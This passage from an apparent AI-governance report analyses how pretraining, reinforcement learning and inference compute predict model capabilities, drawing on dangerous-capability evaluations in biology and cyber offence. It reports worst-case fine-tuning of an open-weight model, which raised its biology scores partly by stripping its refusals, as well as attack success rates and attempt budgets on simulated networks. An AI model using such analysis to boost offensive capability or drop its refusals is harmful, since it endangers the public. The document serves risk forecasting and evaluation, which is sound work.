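Before the trial, subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the group with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12 per cent of the other group. Both figures were far too high, so the forecasters underestimated how hard the work was. But the ratio between the two predictions, 2.25, lies within the interval, so the trial can't show that they were wrong about how much models help. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

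Hong and colleagues chose these models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but the models gave participants no clear advantage in the laboratory. One likely reason is that experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

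Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a photograph to a model. If poor use was the main obstacle, AI could help people more as they get better at using it, even without more training compute. However, people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough.

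The trial's age is another limit. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and newer systems built for biology make fewer errors with DNA sequences. The researchers caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder, and it did not test whether models help people who already have training.

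The trial also didn't compare models trained with different amounts of compute, so it can't show whether ten times the compute would make a model more helpful. Testing that would require a very large experiment. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed with the weaker model, detecting a doubling of that rate with a stronger one would take roughly 320 people in each group, given the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Comparing four models would take nearly 1,300 people, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

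## Reasoning training and the link between compute and capability

When European legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of the compute used to train a language model, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. Forecasters could therefore treat total training compute as pretraining compute with little error. This became unreliable after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, because developers have since moved a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning. A FLOP of reinforcement learning can raise some test scores far more than a FLOP of pretraining, while leaving others unchanged.

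### Learning from checked answers

Reasoning training starts from a model that has finished pretraining and has usually had some fine-tuning on worked solutions. The developer needs problems with answers that a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with automatic tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study done largely at Meta, had a model write 16 separate attempts at each problem, with up to 12,288 tokens of thinking in each. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

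advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, and the advantage is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the others less probable. Over many rounds, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step or trying another approach when one fails, become more common without anyone having to demonstrate them. Barber and Denain cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that models trained on checkable tasks spontaneously develop strategies that resemble reasoning.

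If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has about an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. A model that solves it once in 1,000 tries has a chance of under 2 per cent. Reasoning training therefore depends on pretraining to first make the model able to solve such problems occasionally.

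The two kinds of compute also train a model in different ways. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token of text on many subjects, and it rewards predicting what people typically write, including their typical mistakes. Reinforcement learning gives a single reward for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. This provides much less information per FLOP, but the reward measures success at a whole task. Reinforcement learning also teaches the model to make good use of a long answer, which models do poorly after pretraining alone.

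### What the early reasoning models cost

OpenAI has not disclosed how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but Epoch AI's best guess is that it started from GPT-4o and that reasoning training took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. At its highest setting, o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, and 95 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, compared with 50 per cent. Epoch AI says the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference. The trend Denain found across public models supports this. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so 10 per cent more compute would add half a point.

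DeepSeek published more about its training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI reports an estimate that the reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generated some 2 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule needs a small change here, because the model writes its own training text. Writing a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it another 6N. With 37 billion active parameters, that gives

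8 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

which agrees with the estimate. It is about 20 per cent of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3, the base model. For that price, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained without worked solutions, went from 10 to 71 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

The 20 per cent figure is probably much too high, though. Khatri and colleagues give R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as 100,000 hours on H800 chips, or 3.75 per cent of pretraining. The share is also low when measured in FLOP. Epoch AI's notes on estimating compute list an H800's top speed as 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 hours could yield at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Chips run far below their top speed in reinforcement learning. If they run at 5 to 20 per cent of it, as Epoch AI assumes, R1-Zero used between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or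 roughly 1 to 2 per cent of V3's pretraining. The gain in mathematics therefore took even less compute than the usual figure suggests.

Some reasoning models used even less compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates it at under 1 per cent of the base model's pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Llama-Nemotron scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1 and o1. But both developers had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other companies' models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The percentages don't include the compute used to train those models.

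OpenAI's 2025 flagship, GPT-5, took less total training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anyone who ranked the two by total FLOP would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker.

The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning has since risen, but few developers give figures. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. Reflection AI used about twice as much chip time on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its Beam model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), from Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. The Beam and Composer 1.5 figures don't show the share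 at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and both models had relatively modest pretraining.

### Compute that the total leaves out

Llama-Nemotron, which learned its reasoning from another model, is one example of a wider problem with counting training compute. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the output of a larger "teacher", but compute counts usually include only the student's training run. Epoch AI and its co-authors cite DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models this way, so the practice has spread beyond research models.

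Developers also use models to write or sort training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text with GPT-4o, a stronger model, took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. A reward model, which scores answers where no simple check exists, must itself be trained and may have to score millions of them. OpenAI researchers credited reward models for part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

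A curve fitted to student models would make a given ability appear to need very little compute. That is a fair description of the compute needed to copy the ability from a stronger model, but a poor guide to how much the first model to gain it will need. For dangerous capabilities both amounts matter, because the compute the first model needs affects when the ability will appear, and the compute needed to copy it affects how quickly it will spread.

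### Converting gains into compute

Researchers often express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, a measure that Tom Davidson and colleagues applied to post-training in 2023. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without the new method. As Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains, a gain of 2 means that the method reaches the same result with half the compute. For reasoning training, the question is how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. If scores rise by s points for every tenfold increase in compute and the new method adds Δ points, then

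compute-equivalent gain = 10^(Δ/s)

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that reasoning training improved early models' scores on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. If o1's extra training used a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute and had the same effect as adding nine times that pretraining compute, each FLOP of the extra training was worth about 90 FLOP of pretraining.

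These estimates depend heavily on the curve used for the conversion. The table below applies the formula to results from earlier sections. For GPQA and MATH, the slope s comes from Denain's trends. For SecEval (the multiple-choice security test) and Cybench (the hacking challenges), it comes from the two Llama 3.1 models that Shanghai AI Lab tested, which differ about fiftyfold in compute. The change in those two rows is the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

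| Test | Change with reasoning training | Rise per tenfold compute | Implied compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | +29 points | 12 points | 260 |
| MATH, hardest problems | +45 points | 17 points | 440 |
| SecEval | −1.2 points | 17 points | 0.85 |
| Cybench | +6 challenges | 0.6 challenges | 16 billion |

The last figure isn't credible, because the Llama models solved almost no Cybench challenges at either size. Extra compute therefore seemed to make no difference, and any improvement converts to an enormous factor. The first two figures are also well above Epoch AI's estimate of 10, because Denain's trend lines are flatter than Epoch's estimate implies. But the contrast between SecEval and the other benchmarks doesn't depend on the exact slopes. DeepSeek's reasoning training more than doubled the number of hacking challenges solved and barely changed security knowledge.

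The capability boundaries estimated from public models fit this pattern. The boundary for mathematics kept moving, while the boundary for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, changed little. A reasoning model can work out an answer from facts it has, but it can't use a chain of thought to produce the name of a protein that was missing from its training text.

The gain also depends on the base model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. For those tasks, a conversion factor measured on Qwen would have had the wrong sign for Gemma.

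A regulator adjusting a compute figure for reasoning training would need a separate factor for each dangerous capability, and perhaps for each base model. The factor for recalling facts about pathogens would probably be close to 1. The factor for hacking would be much larger, because hacking suits this kind of training: a program can check whether an attack on a practice machine worked.

### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

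Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law that relates reinforcement learning compute to results. Their formula is an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R0 is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B at 2, close to one of the fitted values, the model has made 80 per cent of the gain at twice C_mid and 94 per cent at four times C_mid.

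Their main test used a model with 8 billion parameters and a training recipe they called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. Judging by their charts, the later results closely followed the prediction in both cases. They report a margin of ±0.02 on the ceiling, but this measures the variation between three repeated runs, not the error of the forecast.

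These extrapolations cover 2-fold and 2.8-fold increases in compute, whereas pretraining forecasts have reached hundreds or thousands of times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Once an S-curve has begun to flatten, a forecast over one doubling is unlikely to be far wrong. The fitted constants also apply only to one training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones. Khatri and colleagues designed the formula for choosing between such methods, and extrapolating over a doubling is useful for that.

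They measured success on 1,000 problems held back from the collection they used for training. Scores on this kind of test are the easiest to predict. When they trained with small batches of problems, scores on the held-back problems kept rising after scores on other benchmarks had stalled, so an accurate forecast for one would have misled them about the other.

Cheng and colleagues tested this weakness by predicting scores on other benchmarks. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to 350 steps, at nearly twice the compute. Both curves fitted the early data almost equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts held up for mathematics and for the average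 over all benchmarks, but were unreliable for coding and planning, which are closer than mathematics to what an autonomous attack on a network requires.

### Predicting the result from pretraining

A developer deciding how to split a budget would like to forecast the final score before either stage begins. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, because they could train many small models cheaply and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on lists of possible continuations and used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted

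score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, so f(L) is the score a model reaches when C_RL equals C_ref. The function g is the number of points that each further tenfold increase in C_RL adds.

Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest reference amount of compute, 10^16 FLOP, and 0.99 at the largest, 10^20. It predicted scores before reinforcement learning less well. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope of improvement and the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text.

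Shen and colleagues used the law to estimate how best to divide a fixed budget. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. They found the same pattern when they repeated part of the experiment in ordinary language, using a 1-billion-parameter model saved at 14 points in its training, between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

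This is the best evidence so far that one can forecast through both stages, but it comes from a favourable setting. All the chess models learned from the same kind of text, and pretraining studies had also found that loss tracked ability under that condition. The largest chess runs used less than a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. The law also failed on easy puzzles, where strong models already had nearly perfect scores. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning added little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute.

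*IsoCompute Playbook*, a 2026 study of how to divide the compute for reinforcement learning, finds that results depend on both total compute and how the base model and the training problems interact. Problems that one model sometimes solves may be impossible for a weaker model and too easy for a stronger one, and neither of those two would learn much from them.

### What the base model reveals in advance

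If reinforcement learning only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, a tester could set an upper limit on the model's dangerous skills before that training begins. The tester would give the base model a thousand attempts at each task and assume that the trained model would also fail any task the base model never solved.

The evidence is mixed. On most of the tests that Cheng and colleagues ran, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the base model with one attempt but worse with 1,024, so the base model's results would have been a safe upper limit. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the Qwen model's score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. A tester relying on the base model would have set the limit 17 points too low, and might have been reassured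 by the weak early results.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that models used on 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, against 3.24 for the base model. However, 12.7 per cent of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at that question. The base model might still have used such a strategy if given more attempts. In chess, Shen and colleagues could measure the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5 per cent, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move.

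### Better training or longer answers

Reasoning training can raise a model's score by improving answers of a given length or by making longer answers worthwhile. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that most of the gain comes from length. If he is right, the training compute figure for a model like o1 leaves out much of the compute behind its score, because the long answers take extra compute every time the model is used.

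Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out Ord's argument and replies to it. Ord started from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which show AIME scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in answering compute raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Ord treats the first slope as half the second, so matching a hundredfold increase in answering compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. This figure is sensitive to how the chart is read. If a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 33 points instead of 30, the figure falls to about 4,300.

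Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer answers, but considers the figure of 10,000 weakly supported. The charts have few points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from their compute axes. The slope also depends on the training method. ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of an older method on comparable tests, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of thinking made possible before, so no exchange rate between training and thinking covers every case. The price of a given level of ability also falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, which makes the cost of long answers a less lasting problem than Ord suggests.

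These objections cast more doubt on the exchange rate than on the distinction itself. Forecasters should be wary of any curve that plots scores against training compute alone when the model reaches those scores only by reasoning at length.

The unusually good returns may also fade as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute raises the total by less than a fifth when it starts at 2 per cent of pretraining compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when the two start equal. Epoch AI expected growth in reasoning training to slow to the pace of training compute as a whole once the two reached a similar scale. It also warned that developers could run short of suitable problems.

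### How far further training took one model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download, OpenAI tried to measure directly how much more dangerous further training could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and a compute budget in the millions of dollars. They compared these versions with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields.

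The model's scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. On OpenAI's own four tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

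Extra training barely improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks that require a chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints. Other ways of strengthening the model added at most four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

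This can be reconciled with DeepSeek-R1's large improvement on Cybench because the starting points differ. DeepSeek-V3 had not been through R1's reasoning training, whereas gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The first round of such training can improve hacking skill a lot even if a further, specialised round adds little.

The study usefully estimates how much room for improvement one model had in 2025, but the estimate isn't a strict upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple and their coverage of skills was incomplete. They also did no additional pretraining, which might have given the model knowledge it lacked. A score of zero on the simulated networks also doesn't reflect any progress on individual steps.

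### A broken forecast or a missing input

One could conclude from this evidence that training compute no longer predicts capability. A small reinforcement learning run raised o1's GPQA score by more than Denain's trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, while the same kind of run left other scores unchanged. Forecasters can't tell from total FLOP which result a run will produce.

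The chess results support a less drastic conclusion, that the old forecasts failed because they combined pretraining and reinforcement learning into one total instead of entering them in the formula separately. Shen and colleagues could predict the scores of runs they had left out of the fit from pretraining loss and reinforcement learning compute together. I find this explanation more convincing for a developer that keeps its training recipe fixed and cares about a skill it can check automatically.

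However, the two compute figures are not enough to predict capability when the training recipe or the skill changes. The choice of training problems determines which abilities improve, and FLOP don't measure that choice. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, the practice tasks and simulated settings in which models learn. A developer that bought a large collection of hacking environments could change its model's cyber skill without changing either compute figure.

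Outsiders are in a worse position, because they often know neither figure. On OpenAI's o1 chart, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added about 16 points on AIME. Someone who knew a model's pretraining compute exactly, but its reinforcement learning compute only to within a factor of ten, could therefore predict its score only to within about 16 points. No study described here has measured the corresponding gain for network attacks or for help with a pathogen.

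## Computation and tools at the time of use

The amount of compute used in a model's pretraining and reinforcement learning does not determine a single score for hacking. The same parameters produce different results depending on how many tokens and attempts a tester allows, which tools the model can use and what software manages its work. For instance, better managing software nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software repairs, and limits on length and speed removed almost a third of the persuasive effect of the models that debated against experts.

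A model's success also depends on the information the tester provides. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes four models attacking 1,148 simulated networks, with up to 300 turns and one hour per attempt. All four succeeded much more often when the researchers named the services to attack and the known flaws in them. With that help, GPT-5.6-Luna completed 23.5 per cent of the attacks. Adding many unrelated business machines to the network lowered each model's success rate by about 10 percentage points.

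### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. One tester could report the first figure and another the second, and both would be right.

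The formula overestimates the success rate when attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a test 10 per cent of the time, but lacks knowledge it needs for the other half. Its average success rate is again 5 per cent, but 20 attempts at each task raise its score to only 44 per cent, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

An attempt can also change the target, for example by alerting a defender. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking puzzles and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. They thought that well-resourced attackers might manage this many if they were working on their own machines, searching open-source code for flaws. Needing so many attempts would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on somebody else's live system.

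Extra attempts also help little unless somebody can tell which one worked. In the example above, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 answers is right. A person who can't recognise a right answer and picks at random still has only a 5 per cent chance of being right.

One way to choose among sampled answers without checking them is to take the most common one. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the consensus of many samples did not improve the score on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, part of OpenAI's assessment of biological risk. Voting corrects random errors but not consistent ones. If a model chooses the right option 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong option 45 per cent of the time, a vote over enough samples will almost always pick the wrong one, even though ten samples have a 99 per cent chance of including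 the right one.

An attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, whereas checking a laboratory protocol can take weeks. This is a reason to expect extra inference compute to help more with network attacks than with pathogens. OpenAI's result is only weak evidence for that, because it covers one test and one way of combining answers.

### Larger token budgets

Testers can also let a single attempt run for longer. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on private hacking tasks. Each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost around $10, and the most expensive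 cost less than $60. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2 million could wrongly conclude that such a model was well below a capability threshold. The gain is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

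The value of a larger budget varies widely between tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when an attempt grew too long for a model to read at once, a summary replaced the earlier part. The average gains were:

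| Test | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

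The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests look small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that performance on those tests rose by about 25 per cent as the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

Cyber scores kept rising for longer. On AISI's 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after completing few of the steps and Mythos Preview after completing many. McFadyen and colleagues used a lenient threshold, counting any gain of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens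 as improvement. The curves for some older models are less certain at the upper end, because AISI ran those models an average of 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only 5 times up to 100 million. AISI nevertheless expects scores on the network to rise further beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

Some of the gains from long attempts depend on feedback that a real user might not have. In the cyber tests, the models were told when they had completed the task, which is fairly realistic for an attacker. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it was not. Even the smaller gain relies on lenient scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in attempts without feedback,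 success rates fell on most tests.

Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets. They solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, though they didn't always need fewer tokens. A trend fitted to scores at a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate both current ability and how fast it is growing. AISI's time-horizon estimates for cyber tasks use a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which AISI calls relatively low. The limit makes models easier to compare, but the estimates don't measure what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

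### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

If a smaller model can match a larger one by using more tokens, a forecaster needs to know how many more. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates this number. Ruiloba Portilla made the estimate during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The estimate does not necessarily reflect MIRI's view.

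The data were public test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and training compute estimates from Epoch AI. On each of four tests, Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. The exchange rate comes from the number of tokens that models at each level of training compute needed to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The published conclusion is that saving one order of magnitude of training compute costs about 1.4 orders of inference compute:

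increase in inference compute = 10^(1.4 × orders of training compute saved)

At the published rate, a model with a tenth of the training compute would need about 25 times (10^1.4) the inference compute. But the token counts don't match that rate, because 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, a difference of 1.16 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If both models had the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters, the one with a tenth of the training compute would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters. It would then use about 8 times as many operations as the larger model if it used 25 times as many tokens, and about 4.5 times as many if it used 14 times as many tokens. Actual models depart from that ratio, so these figures only indicate how much the choice of unit matters.

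The estimate is also weak because it rests on one score on one test. The models came from different developers and periods, so differences in reasoning training or data could be mistaken for an effect of token use. The result is best treated as a rough figure for science questions, and forecasters shouldn't apply it to hacking without further evidence.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, reached a similar figure before reasoning models existed. They studied several techniques, including searching ahead in a board game and sampling many solutions to a problem. For most language tasks, except those that depend on specific facts, they expected that 1 to 2 orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. They wrote that for tasks whose solutions are easy to check, 5 to 6 orders of magnitude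 more inference compute could replace 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute.

Results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote many candidate programs for each coding problem, show why checking matters. When any correct program among all the samples counted, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that sampling could replace several orders of magnitude of training compute. When the system had to choose ten programs to submit, sampling could replace only about one order of magnitude, and this required 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. That figure is close to the 1.4 from GPQA, but it measures the value of more samples rather than longer reasoning.

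Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that hacking may be a task where solutions are easy to check. If they are right, a small model with many attempts could come much closer to matching a large one at hacking than on GPQA. However, they had little confidence in the larger trade-off between training and inference compute, because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data. In mathematics, a similar system stopped improving after a certain number of samples, even when a single correct sample was enough to count as success.

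Ruiloba Portilla also found that returns levelled off among models from every period studied, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. The exchange rate therefore stops applying at some point, because a small model may never reach the larger one's score. Ruiloba Portilla did not analyse repeated sampling, where Villalobos and Atkinson had found the largest exchange.

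A comparison of two OpenAI models released together suggests that the gain from additional tokens depends on the task. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had about nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b. It gained 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that larger models gain more from tokens on harder and longer tasks. The evidence is better for difficulty than for length, which the analysis did not measure directly, and each model's line has only two points. If the pattern holds, extra tokens would do least to make up for a smaller training run when an attack is long.

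A 25-fold increase in inference compute would be very expensive for a company that serves millions of users, but an attacker may need only one success. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model like this would use about 7 × 10^18 FLOP on an attempt of 100 million tokens, around one 400,000th of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Even 25 such attempts would take far less compute than training a larger model.

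### Gains that don't come from the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, group such improvements under the name "non-model gains", meaning gains that don't come from a better base model. They distinguish three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model runs. They cite a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own answers.
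- Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, specialised fine-tuning and software that coordinates several models. Their example is Big Sleep, Google's system for finding software flaws, which gives a model a code browser and a debugger.
- Asset gain comes from something that the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data, government expertise or special hardware.

These gains can combine. A cyber agent might use better tools to find a flaw and extra inference compute to try many ways of exploiting it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that even a small compute budget raised a cyber agent's score by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting level.

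Goemans and colleagues argue that these gains weaken safety approaches that rely mainly on testing a model before release. Developers can't anticipate every system that other people will build, and others can freely copy a good design once somebody publishes it. The base model may still limit what software and extra tokens can achieve, and many of the most impressive systems run on leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that the strongest models may continue to set the upper limit, but argue that more people will be able to reach a dangerous level below it. Forecasters therefore need to estimate separately when the best-equipped laboratory will be able to do something and when many attackers will.

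They consider inference gains the most promising to forecast, because researchers have begun to find scaling laws for them. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, though experiments can measure how much a particular tool or program adds. Even the present size of asset gains is hard to establish. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as 1,000 times the pretraining compute would have, but the value of a secret dataset could be far smaller or larger.

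### Inference during deployment and during training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of using more inference compute depend on whether developers use it to serve users or to train better models. If they use it to serve users, a given number of chips can run fewer copies of a new model. If each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the developer can immediately use the model for only 1 per cent as many tasks. Stealing a model also becomes less attractive to someone who wants to run it at scale, because the thief still has to pay for the inference compute.

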